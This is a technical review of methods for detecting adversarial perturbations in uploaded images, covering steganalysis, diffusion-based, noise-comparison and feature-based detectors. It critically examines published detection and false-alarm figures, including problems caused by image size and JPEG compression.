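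This second formula also helps explain why steganalysis begins by subtracting a prediction from each pixel. For a 256×256 image with a one-step change and σ = 32, the separation is only 0.18. If subtracting the prediction reduces σ to 4 and leaves the perturbation intact, the separation rises to 11. The Fourier detector measures the picture's content at full strength, which may hide the faintest attacks.

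When the service shrinks a photograph, n depends on whether the detector runs before or after resizing. The full photograph has more pixels, but shrinking averages pixels together, which reduces independent noise. For a pattern coarse enough to survive shrinking, this reduction exactly offsets the loss of pixels, so in this model a detector of known patterns does equally well before and after resizing.

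### The square root law

Steganalysts have studied the same problem for longer, asking how much data people can hide in a larger picture without raising the risk of detection. Their usual answer is the square root law. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the law with a picture that has four times as many elements as another but can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

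Suppose someone changes the values of k pixels by one step each in a picture of n pixels, and a detector counts unusual pairs of neighbours. Each change adds roughly one to the count, but the count also varies at random between ordinary pictures, by an amount proportional to √n. The changes therefore stand out only if k is large compared with √n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) also states that the number of symbols someone can safely alter grows in proportion to √n.

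An attack with a fixed budget per colour value changes nearly all n values, far more than √n, and becomes easier to detect as the picture grows. If the attack's ℓ2 size is fixed instead, rounding limits how many values it can change. Spread evenly over the 36 million colour values of a 12-megapixel photograph, an ℓ2 change of 84 steps would move each value by 0.014 steps, and rounding would erase it. The attacker would have to concentrate it in about 7,056 one-step changes, which is 18 times √n for a 224×224 picture but only 1.2 times √n for the photograph. If so few changes could still fool a classifier that used the whole photograph, the law suggests that they would be very hard to detect.

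The law assumes that the person hiding the message has an imperfect model of ordinary pictures. Someone with a perfect model could hide an amount proportional to n, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that nobody is likely to have one for complex material such as digital media. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, still considers it a robust rule of thumb.

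Real photographs follow this law only loosely. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) cut pictures of several sizes from the same large photographs, choosing areas with a similar mix of texture. They hid data at 0.4 bits per pixel in the 256×256 pictures and at 0.225 bits per pixel, the rate the law prescribes, in the 512×512 ones. A neural network should have detected the data equally well at both sizes, but its accuracy was 69% on the small pictures and 62% on the large ones.

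They then adjusted the messages until a second network was about 76% to 77% accurate at every size:

| Picture | Bits per pixel by the law | Bits per pixel at equal accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256×256 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 512×512 | 0.225 | 0.320 |
| 1024×1024 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

The largest pictures could hide more than twice as much as the law predicts, so these networks gained much less from extra pixels than expected. This may be partly because noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, which limits the benefit of extra pixels as it does with tile scores. The law also describes the best possible detector, and these networks may have made poor use of the larger pictures.

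Changing the image size also changed the errors. Planolles and colleagues trained a third network on 512×512 pictures. It wrongly flagged about 29% of ordinary pictures at 256×256 and 16% at 1024×1024, but it missed more hidden messages at the larger size. A service that runs one detector on uploads of different sizes could have the same problem. In two other networks they checked, adjusting the threshold for the new size did not restore accuracy.

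### Fourier detection at 32, 64 and 128 pixels

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* provides a direct test of the size model on adversarial images. The researchers reduced ImageNet pictures to three sizes, trained a classifier for each and attacked it. They then ran the Fourier detector on the pictures alone, replacing logistic regression with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The attacks in the first four rows had a budget of about 8/255. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the detector missed:

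| Attack | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.33% | 0% | 0% |
| BIM (multi-step FGSM) | 12.67% | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| PGD | 11.67% | 4.33% | 2.67% |
| AutoAttack | 11.00% | 4.33% | 0.67% |
| DeepFool | 53.00% | 48.33% | 51.67% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.33% | 46.00% | 41.33% |

As the model would suggest, attacks with a fixed budget became easier to detect as the pictures grew, while detection of the two that minimise the perturbation stayed near chance. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision. If the test had equal numbers of ordinary and attacked pictures, these scores imply that the detector flagged ordinary pictures just as often as Carlini-Wagner attacks at every size. In that case, detection of Carlini-Wagner only appeared to improve at 128×128 because the detector flagged more pictures of both kinds.

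The same calculation makes the AutoAttack results look much less useful. At 128×128 the detector missed only 0.67% of attacks but flagged about 33% of ordinary pictures. It flagged about 34% of ordinary pictures at 32×32 and 39% at 64×64.

The gain from size was also smaller than the model predicts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detection and false alarm rates can be used to calculate the separation between clean and attacked images. For AutoAttack, it rises from about 1.6 at 32×32 to 2.0 and then 2.9 at 128×128. For PGD, it rises from 1.5 to 2.1 and then 2.9. The separation less than doubled with sixteen times as many pixels, while the model predicts a fourfold increase. The detector may have had too few examples to use the larger pictures well, because each 128×128 picture has 49,152 magnitudes and the researchers used only 1,500 samples per attack.

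The kind of picture matters too. On celebrity portraits, the detector missed 30.67% of PGD attacks at 32×32 pixels and 4.67% at 64×64, where the separation was nearly three times as large. Faces have large smooth areas and resemble one another, which may make a perturbation easier to detect.

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are a weaker test of the model, because a detector that cannot find an attack at any image size gives flat results whether the true separation is constant, falling or slowly rising. Detection of AutoAttack also stayed close to chance at all three sizes, even though its budget was fixed at 1/255 per colour value. Extra pixels help only once the trace is strong enough for the detector to learn.

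### Diffusion models and the test at 512 pixels

Two of the same researchers later tried a much more elaborate way of revealing the trace. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model, a neural network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Their detector works as follows:

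1. Run the diffusion model backwards, turning the incoming picture step by step into something that resembles pure noise.
2. Run it forwards again to rebuild the picture from that noise.
3. Give the rebuilt picture to a second network, trained to tell rebuilt ordinary pictures from rebuilt attacked ones.

The rebuilt picture is never quite the same as the original. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures, so the researchers expected it to distort attacked ones in a different and recognisable way. The second network looks for these distortions, so the reconstruction did not need to be perfect.

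For each attack, they collected 10,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 10,000 successfully attacked ones, and kept a tenth for testing. With PGD at the very small budget of 1/255, the results at two sizes were:

| Picture | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 224×224 | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| 512×512 | 98.5% | 2.6% |

Detection improved while false alarms fell by more than two-thirds, so a different threshold alone can't explain the gain. The separation rises by 37%, from about 3.0 to 4.1. The simple model predicts an increase of about 130% for this change in size, so the gain is again smaller than expected. Size may not have caused the gain, because the researchers used a different diffusion model for each size. They compared the two sizes only on this attack.

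The method also did well on attacks that the Fourier detector could not find. At 224×224, it caught 90.1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with a false alarm rate of 12.4%. The paper gives 93.6% and 7.0% for DeepFool, but all the figures in that row are the same as those for Square Attack at 2/255, so one row may be a copying error.

Training on faint perturbations helped the detector catch stronger ones of the same kind, but Lorenz and colleagues describe its transfer to unfamiliar attacks as very low. SRNet, trained only on FGSM, also caught PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The two studies used different classifiers and attack settings, so their results don't establish which detector generalises better, but a team that cannot predict the attack has more reason to start with SRNet.

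The diffusion method is also very slow. By default, rebuilding one picture takes 1,000 steps, each of which runs a large network. Taking fewer steps made the detector less accurate:

| Steps | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 77.8% | 17.2% |
| 750 | 85.3% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 96.3% | 4.1% |

At 1,000 steps per picture, the photo service would need ten billion network runs a day, plus the runs that turn each picture into noise. The method is therefore hardly practical as a first check on every picture, but it could serve as a second check on a small number of flagged ones.

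Lorenz and colleagues believed they were the first to report detection results at 512×512 pixels. Nobody seems to have published a test of a detector for faint perturbations on larger images since. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 46 times as many pixels as their largest images, and detection has so far improved too unevenly with image size to predict how a detector would perform on such a photograph.

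## Finding an attack from how the classifier responds

A perturbation can be too faint to show in the pixels, but a successful attack always changes the classifier's answer. Some detectors therefore examine how the classifier behaves. They may alter the image slightly and check whether the answer changes, measure how unusual the classifier's internal calculations are, or count particular signals within those calculations.

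### Changing the image and comparing the answers

Slightly smoothing an ordinary photograph rarely changes how a classifier labels it. Smoothing an attacked photograph often does, because it disturbs the perturbation. Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it, relies on this difference. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, describe its score as the largest change in the predicted probabilities:

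score(x) = maxᵢ ‖h(x) − h(sᵢ(x))‖₁

Here h(x) is the list of probabilities for image x, sᵢ(x) is the i-th simplified copy, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. With three labels, the calculation for one copy might look like this:

| Image | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Sum of differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.10 |
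| Attacked | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.70 |

Aldahdooh and colleagues used three simplified copies of each colour picture, one with only 32 levels per colour and two made with different smoothing filters. Other detectors make different harmless changes, such as adding random noise or, in test-time padding, putting a border around the picture before classifying it again.

Noise affects attacked images more than ordinary ones, even though ordinary images are also close to a boundary between labels. Yu and colleagues explain that an ordinary image is close to the boundary in only a few directions, which a gradient finds easily but random noise almost never finds. A standard attack moves the image just across the boundary into a small pocket where the classifier gives the wrong label, and noise can easily push it out again.

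They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the ResNet-101 classifier and report that the change in probabilities after adding noise perfectly separated standard attacks from ordinary pictures. But their graph plots only the middle 40% of each group, so it leaves out the ordinary pictures with unusual changes, which cause most false alarms.

Noise is less effective at detecting an attack that pushes the image well past the boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second test that counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the label. Images pushed far past the boundary need many more steps than ordinary ones. This test requires the classifier's weights, which an outside company checking images for a commercial service would not have.

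### How Falcon adds noise

Shen and colleagues designed Falcon for such an outside company. It uses only the labels and confidence scores that the service returns. In one example, noise of strength 0.1 changed the label of an attacked picture of a football, while the original picture kept its label up to a strength of 2.4. Noise of any strength between those two values would distinguish the pictures.

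Random noise spread over the whole picture often fails to do this, because it also disturbs the parts that the classifier needs to recognise an ordinary image. Falcon chooses where to add noise, and how much, separately for each image:

1. An autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it. Shen and colleagues train this network only on ordinary images, so it reproduces their main shapes but loses some fine detail.
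2. Falcon takes the difference between the image and the rebuilt version. This difference, the residual n, consists mostly of edges and texture. In an attacked image, it also contains part of the perturbation.
3. A second network chooses a strength, σ, for the residual.
4. Falcon sends the service both the original image x and the altered image x + σn, and compares the two answers.

The added "noise" is therefore not random. If n is the original minus the rebuilt version, step 4 exaggerates fine detail, much like the sharpening filter in photo software.

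The second network learns to choose σ by minimising

1/σ + 0.1·‖σn‖

The first term favours strong noise, which is more likely to disturb an attack. The second keeps the altered image close to the original so that ordinary images keep their labels. If ‖σn‖ is the Euclidean size of the change, the sum is smallest when σ = √(10/‖n‖). A residual of size 2.5 would get a strength of 2, and one of size 10 a strength of 1. The ideal strength thus depends only on the size of the residual, not on how close the image is to a change of label.

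The placement of the noise matters much more than its strength. Shen and colleagues tested this with DSA, an attack on commercial services that two of them had helped develop. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the full version of Falcon detected 90.0% of DSA attacks on ImageNet. Detection fell to 84.7% at best when every image got the same strength of noise, and to 51.1% when random noise replaced the residual.

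Falcon's score combines the change in label with the change in confidence:

score = Flag + (1 − cos(y₁, y₂))

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The lists y₁ and y₂ hold the confidence scores before and after adding noise, and their cosine is 1 when the scores have the same proportions in both lists. In the three-label example above, the ordinary image would score 0.004 and the attacked one 1.26.

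Both parts are useful because each detects a different attack better. PGD often makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label, so noise may lower the confidence without changing the label. The cosine alone detected PGD with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.85 for Flag, but Flag did better on Carlini-Wagner, with 0.94 against 0.89.

### Falcon's results

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon on four datasets, using ten attacks on the ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the attacks, at a 5% false alarm rate. MagNet, an older detector, also uses an autoencoder but compares the image directly with the rebuilt version.

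| Dataset | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Falcon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–46% | 2–84% | 85–94% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes) | 24–86% | 33–82% | 94–99% |
| ImageNet-1000 (all 1,000 classes) | 17–65% | 30–66% | 89–94% |
| CelebA (faces of 100 people) | 40–52% | 50–69% | 89–98% |

The researchers describe ImageNet and CelebA as high-resolution, but they reduced the ImageNet pictures to 256×256 pixels.

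Falcon was also trained on the ten-class dataset and tested on all 1,000 classes, since an outside company may not have a service's full list of labels. It still caught 80% to 85% of attacks. Feature squeezing's detection rate for PGD fell from 60% to 23%, which is hard to explain because feature squeezing learns only its threshold from training pictures. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the older detectors.

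Shen and colleagues tested detection on services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, using 100 ordinary pictures and four attacks that don't require access to the classifier's internals. Detection rates ranged from 78% to 96% and averaged 87%, so the "about 80%" in their summary is closer to the worst results. The false alarm rate was exactly 5% on all six services, presumably because they adjusted the threshold for each one. With five false alarms in 100 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%.

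Falcon may have trouble getting its false alarm rate much below 5%. In a version that used only labels, adding noise changed the classifier's label for 5.28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the full version, each of those pictures would score at least 1, while a picture that keeps its label can't score above 1. To bring false alarms below 5.28%, the threshold would have to rise above 1, and Falcon would then miss every attacked picture that kept its label. The researchers' proposed fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag all of the 5.28%, or about 528,000 ordinary pictures a day on a photo service with ten million daily uploads.

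The labels-only version caught 87.3% of DSA attacks, so by the same reasoning the full version could not catch more than that with false alarms at 5%. But the reported figure is 90.0%. The two tests may have used different pictures or separately trained networks.

Falcon also has to train on pictures similar to those it will check. With AutoAttack, a version trained on CIFAR-10 caught 59% of attacks on ImageNet-1000, compared with 94% for one trained on ImageNet-1000. Versions trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 caught 6% and 9% of attacks on CelebA faces, little more than the 5% of ordinary faces they wrongly flagged. The version trained on ImageNet-1000 caught about a third of the attacks on faces, perhaps because some of its training pictures included people.

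Detectors that look for sensitivity to noise can also miss patches. Shen and colleagues put patches covering 6% to 10% of the picture on 3,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the attacked pictures were not always more sensitive to noise than the originals. A patch can change a picture so much that it lies far from any of the classifier's decision boundaries.

### Measuring where an image falls among the internal features

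Each layer of a classifier converts the image into a new list of numbers, called internal features. Similar images usually produce similar lists, so a detector can treat each list as a point in space and check whether a new image's point is in an unusual place.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest ordinary pictures, the usual estimate is

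LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

LID is about 1.7 when a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 15 when they are at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4. The second pattern is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of the volume inside a sphere is near its surface. Ordinary pictures tend to lie on a sheet with fewer dimensions. A perturbation can push a picture off that sheet in many directions, which usually raises LID. The detector calculates LID from the image classifier's features and trains a second, simple classifier on the values for ordinary, noisy and attacked pictures.

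Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far the point is from the average for each label, taking the normal spread into account. A feature three units above average is much more unusual if it normally varies by one unit than if it normally varies by ten.

Another way to detect attacks is to train a small network, or "head", on a model's internal features. The 2017 detector network uses features from one of the classifier's middle layers, and VoteAlign uses features from CLIP.

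### Older detectors on ImageNet

Some of these detectors did well on small pictures but much worse on ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues collected ImageNet results from earlier papers in 2021 and ran their own tests on the 64×64-pixel pictures of Tiny-ImageNet. Their Tiny-ImageNet figures are averages over 17 attacks that used the classifier's weights:

| Detector | ImageNet, earlier papers | Tiny-ImageNet, their own tests |
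| --- | --- | --- |
| LID | 82% detection, about 14.5% false alarms | 46% detection, 8% false alarms |
| Feature squeezing | 43% of FGSM attacks, 64% of BIM attacks | 29% detection, 5% false alarms |
| MagNet | Poor scaling, many false alarms | 1% detection, 1% false alarms |

The reviewers attribute LID's performance to the greater noise in ImageNet photographs, which makes it harder to find the boundary between ordinary and attacked pictures. In their own tests, LID's performance also depended heavily on the strength of the attack. It caught 97.5% of PGD attacks at 16/255 but raised no alarms for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

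MagNet needs a good reconstruction of the original picture. An autoencoder can rebuild a handwritten digit almost perfectly, but on grass or gravel it makes larger errors that can easily exceed the effect of a faint perturbation. A strict threshold then misses the attacks, as on Tiny-ImageNet, while a looser one flags many ordinary photographs. The reviewers add that training such autoencoders on large datasets takes a lot of computing power.

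Newer detectors have improved on these results. Shen and colleagues found that feature squeezing detected 60% of PGD attacks on ImageNet, MagNet 66% and Falcon 93%, all at a 5% false alarm rate. Falcon doesn't need an accurate reconstruction because it uses reconstruction errors only to decide where to add noise. VoteAlign has since achieved far lower false alarm rates on ImageNet using features from a large pretrained model.

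Shen and colleagues say the extra detail in high-resolution images misleads feature squeezing and MagNet, but resolution can't be the whole explanation, because in their own tests feature squeezing did much better on ImageNet than on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The recent tests use ImageNet images of about the same size as the older tests did, so they don't establish whether the newer detectors would work on full-size photographs.

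### Reading particular features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal features as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The few nonzero entries, called active units, may each correspond to something specific, such as a texture or a kind of object. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector that looks for units that attacks tend to activate.

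The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, so their results may not carry over to an ordinary image classifier. The attacks tried to make the model describe something that wasn't in the picture. SAEgis works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on 500,000 samples to reproduce the model's internal features. It has 32,768 units and uses 64 at a time.
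2. Run 800 ordinary pictures and 100 attacked ones through the model. For each unit, calculate an activity score for each picture and average it over both groups. The score is higher if the unit responds strongly or in many parts of the picture.
3. Keep the 256 units whose average scores are furthest above their averages for ordinary pictures.
4. For each new picture, count how many of those 256 units are active.

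The model processes a picture as a set T of small regions. If aᵢₜ is the activity of unit i in region t, the detection score is

N(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σᵢ 1(aᵢₜ > 0)

The expression 1(aᵢₜ > 0) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so N(x) is the average number of active suspicious units per region. If a picture had four regions with 3, 1, 0 and 4 active units, its score would be 2. The researchers used 100 ordinary pictures to set the threshold for a 2% false alarm rate, so the threshold depended on the two or three highest scores.

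The best version averaged the scores from three layers. It detected between 91% and 100% of attacks when the test images and attacks were of the same kinds as those used to choose the units.

SAEgis also coped better with new kinds of picture than a simpler detector that checks whether a picture's internal features are closer to the average for ordinary pictures or the average for attacked ones. In one test, the researchers set up both detectors on medical images, then ran them on 100 ordinary and 100 attacked everyday photographs. Both caught every attack. The reported precision implies that the simpler detector raised 78 false alarms and SAEgis raised 22, which is still 11 times the target rate.

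The autoencoder's reconstruction error was useless for detection, because it was almost the same for ordinary and attacked pictures.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

A detector that learns from examples of attacks may recognise only the kinds it trained on. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, use a test protocol that can reveal this. Their detector records how information passes through the classifier as a graph. Each node describes the activity of one part of a layer, and each link shows how one part feeds into the next. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of ordinary pictures from those of attacked ones. The protocol has three stages:

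1. Train and test the detector on the same attack.
2. Train it on a mixture of all the attacks and test it on each one separately.
3. Train it only on attacks that use the classifier's weights and test it on attacks that don't, then do the reverse.

Only the third stage tests detectors on unfamiliar attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues point out that good results in the second stage don't show that a detector can handle all attacks, because it has trained on every kind used in that stage.

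NeuroTrace did surprisingly well in the third stage. At a nominal 1% false alarm rate, it caught 90.5% of PGD attacks after training on PGD and 96.7% after training only on attacks made without the classifier's weights, although a detector has no obvious reason to do better on an attack it hasn't trained on. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 30 ordinary and 30 attacked pictures, in which each picture counts for 3.3 percentage points. With so few ordinary pictures, a 1% false alarm rate means no false alarms, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

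The attacks were also unusually strong, changing each colour value in CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255. Strong attacks of different kinds may all disrupt the classifier in obvious ways, so the result doesn't show that NeuroTrace would recognise faint attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

The same kind of test exposed a serious weakness in the simpler detector that the SAEgis researchers used for comparison. They set up both detectors with examples from an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on a newer one, M-Attack. The table gives the detection rates on one set of everyday photographs:

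| Detector | Examples from M-Attack | Examples from SSA-CWA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average features, one layer | 87% | 4% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 95% | 35% |
| Average features, three layers | 100% | 100% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 100% | 99% |

The single layer was a late one, which passes information about the image to the language model. When SAEgis used only the first layer of the image encoder, it caught 91% of the new attacks. For unfamiliar attacks, choosing the right layers therefore mattered more than using a sparse autoencoder. The researchers suggest that attacks vary in how they affect late layers but leave similar fine textures in early ones.

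A detector that catches an attack made on the real classifier can miss the same attack made on a substitute. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, LID caught 94% of PGD attacks at 8/255 when the attacker used the real classifier's weights, but only 3% when the attacker used a substitute. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rate fell from 91% to 8%. For many services, an attack made on a substitute is more realistic, since few attackers have the real weights. A team that trains a detector on attacks should therefore also test it on attacks made with a substitute.

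### Access, cost and dependence on known attacks

| | Comparing answers | Measuring position among features | Reading particular features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Feature squeezing, Falcon | LID, Mahalanobis distance, trained heads | SAEgis |
| Access needed | Labels and confidence scores | Internal features | Internal features |
| Extra work per image | One or more extra runs of the classifier | Usually small, but seconds for NeuroTrace | Small |
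| Attack examples needed | Usually none | Usually many | As few as ten |

Comparing answers is the only option for an outside company that can't examine the classifier. The overhead depends mainly on the number of extra queries. Falcon needs two queries per image, one of which the service would make anyway, while feature squeezing needs four. Randomized smoothing, which tests many noisy copies, needs about 1,000. On Baidu's service, Falcon took 1.6 seconds per image and randomized smoothing took 700 seconds, mostly because of the time needed to communicate with the service.

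When Falcon ran alongside the classifier, it took about 0.2 seconds per image. At that speed, the photo service would need about 23 machines working continuously to check ten million uploads a day. For NeuroTrace, Ben Hmida and colleagues estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds to extract one graph, but their measurements for CIFAR-10 pictures range from 16 to 21 seconds. At 16 seconds per image, the photo service would need about 1,850 machines.

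Detectors that use internal features can require much less computation, because the classifier already computes those features. The sparse autoencoder adds little work once trained, and SAEgis gave reasonable results with only ten attacked images, although it also needed 800 ordinary ones. LID takes longer to train but adds little delay to each classification.

Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend focusing on detectors that train only on ordinary pictures, because nobody can collect examples of every future attack. Such a detector still has to suit the service's pictures, as Falcon's poor results on faces show.

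A photo service that runs its own classifier could first check every upload using features from both early and late layers, then run Falcon on the pictures this check flags. If the first check flagged 1% of uploads, one machine could run Falcon on all the flagged pictures in under six hours a day. The second check helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes.

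## Collecting ordinary images that match the service

A detector's false alarm rate depends on which ordinary images it receives. Researchers usually measure this rate on benchmark collections, but real uploads include screenshots, filtered selfies, dark photographs and pictures that several apps have already compressed. A team therefore needs its own collection of ordinary images before it can trust any false alarm rate.

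### How ImageNet differs from uploads

ImageNet pictures went through a selection process that uploads don't. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the ImageNet team searched the web for each label and its synonyms, and kept a picture only if enough paid workers agreed that it matched the label. Dark, blurred or confusing pictures presumably failed this test more often. Most of the pictures the team kept have about a sixtieth as many pixels as a 12-megapixel photograph.

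The subject is also unusually easy to find. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the boxes that mark the labelled objects. Most are near the centre, few are in the corners, and on average they fill about half the picture. To test how much this matters, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures. A ResNet-50 classifier was right on 76% of the original pictures, but on only 47% of the new ones when the object filled a quarter of the frame, and 9% when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object to a corner made less difference than shrinking it.

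They tested classifiers, not attack detectors, but many detectors rely on the classifier's outputs or internal features, which are probably less stable when the subject is small. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that even in ImageNet, more than a fifth of the pictures contain two or more objects from the dataset's list of labels.

Other differences depend on the service:

| Upload | How it differs from a typical ImageNet picture | Likely effect on a detector |
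| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | Flat colours, sharp text, no camera noise | Unusual pixel statistics |
| Filtered selfie | Smoothed skin, sharpened edges, altered colours | Unusual pixel statistics |
| Night scene | Strong noise, or smearing from noise reduction | Noise resembles a perturbation |
| Forwarded picture | Several rounds of compression and resizing | Compression marks resemble a perturbation |
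| Rare subject | Few similar pictures in the classifier's training set | Unusual internal features |

More varied images can cause more false alarms, even among benchmark datasets. The detector in *CausAdv* (2024) flagged 10.14% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but 29.82% of ordinary ImageNet images. *CausAdv* attributes the gap partly to CIFAR-10's images being simpler and varying less within each class.

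Switching to another benchmark doesn't necessarily make the test images more like real uploads. *GradID* (2025) describes images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, as high-resolution and reports detection rates of 85.4% to 95.3% on them. But COCO images are typically about 640×480, which is about a fortieth of the pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph.

### A detector that mistook compression for attacks

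The clearest example of the gap between development and service comes from a deepfake competition. Deepfakes are pictures, often of faces, generated or altered with AI. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, set out to detect perturbations that an attacker adds to a fake face so that deepfake classifiers label it real.

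Their first detector cropped each 256×256 picture in three ways, ran eight deepfake classifiers on every crop, and recorded how much each classifier's output changed. This gave 24 numbers per picture. The team trained two simple models on these numbers from 1,001 pictures to recognise attacks, then tested them on another 1,001. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.971 and a random forest 0.981. Fewer than 0.5% of the team's own generated faces caused a false alarm before they were attacked.

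The team then ran the random forest on the competition's 24,404 test images. The false alarm rate depended heavily on JPEG quality, a setting that runs up to 100, with lower values discarding more detail:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Pictures | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
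| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

These groups contain 6,002 pictures, about a quarter of the collection, and their combined false alarm rate is about 27%. Even the lowest rate among them is more than thirteen times the 0.5% rate from development.

The organisers gave no compression history, so Kim and colleagues estimated quality from visible block marks in each picture. The table therefore links false alarms more directly to blockiness than to the true JPEG setting.

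In a separate check, the researchers altered twenty real photographs and compared the resulting 24 numbers with the pattern typical of suspected attacks. A score of 1 means identical proportions. JPEG compression scored between 0.92 and 0.96, faint random noise 0.89, rotation about 0.82, and blur between 0.67 and 0.77.

JPEG compression plausibly resembles an attack because both add faint, structured detail to an image. JPEG describes each 8×8 block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, which leaves faint, regular errors inside the blocks and small jumps between them. Cropping a picture and resizing it for a classifier changes how this detail lines up with the classifier's input, so the classifier's answers can change in both cases. The researchers didn't test this mechanism in isolation, but they concluded that compression marks and attacks were mixed in their signal.

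### What the deepfake team tried next

Kim and colleagues next measured each picture's Mahalanobis distance from the average features for each label. With features from one layer of a classifier, the AUC for separating attacks from compressed real photographs was 0.022 at one JPEG quality and 0.182 at another. Both are far below 0.5, which means the compressed photographs were usually farther from the averages than the attacks were.

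Combining five layers gave an AUC of 1.000 on a trial set with 100 pictures each of real faces, unattacked fakes, compressed real faces and attacks. On the full test collection, the same method detected nothing, not even the team's own 1,002 attacked pictures. The researchers had recalculated the averages and spreads on the larger, more varied collection, which raised the typical distance from 224 to 1,514, but the decision rule was still set for the old scale. They tried five repairs, but the method still detected at most 4.4% of their own attacks.

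Their third approach replaced each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood, which smooths away fine detail, and measured how much a deepfake classifier's raw output changed. It needed no statistical model of ordinary pictures. The raw output matters because probabilities very close to 0 or 1 hide large changes. With one classifier, filtering changed the raw output by an average of 31 for attacks and 0.85 for real pictures. The attack figure fell to 0.30 when the team calculated it from probabilities.

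Only one of the six classifiers they compared, called EFFORT, worked well across different kinds of fake:

| Attacked pictures | AUC before compression | AUC after JPEG at quality 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's competition entries | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated faces | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Swapped faces | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Combining several filters raised the 0.79 to 0.88, but no combination was usable at quality 70 or below. The last column is the relevant one for a service whose app recompresses uploads, but even those AUCs don't give the false alarm rate at a working threshold.

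### Changes made before the attack

Ordinary processing can also affect detection when it happens before the attack, for example when an attacker starts from a noisy photograph. Mu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, designed a detector, HFD, to cope with this. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the incoming picture and note the label.
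2. Choose a random training picture to which the classifier gives the same label.
3. Take the features of both pictures from the classifier's last convolutional layer, just before it decides on a label.
4. Ask a small trained network whether the two sets of features match.

If an attack makes the classifier label a parrot as a zebra, the features should contain traces of both animals and match those of an ordinary zebra poorly.

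The researchers trained HFD on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and copies attacked with BIM at 4/255. They tested it on 10,000 other pictures and their attacked copies, alongside the steganalysis detector ESRM. Neither detector had trained on the altered pictures. The accuracies for attacks at 4/255 were:

| Change before the attack | HFD | ESRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 98.9% | 50.3% |
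| Frost pattern | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| JPEG at quality 95 | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Zoom blur | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| Stronger contrast | 98.6% | 98.9% |
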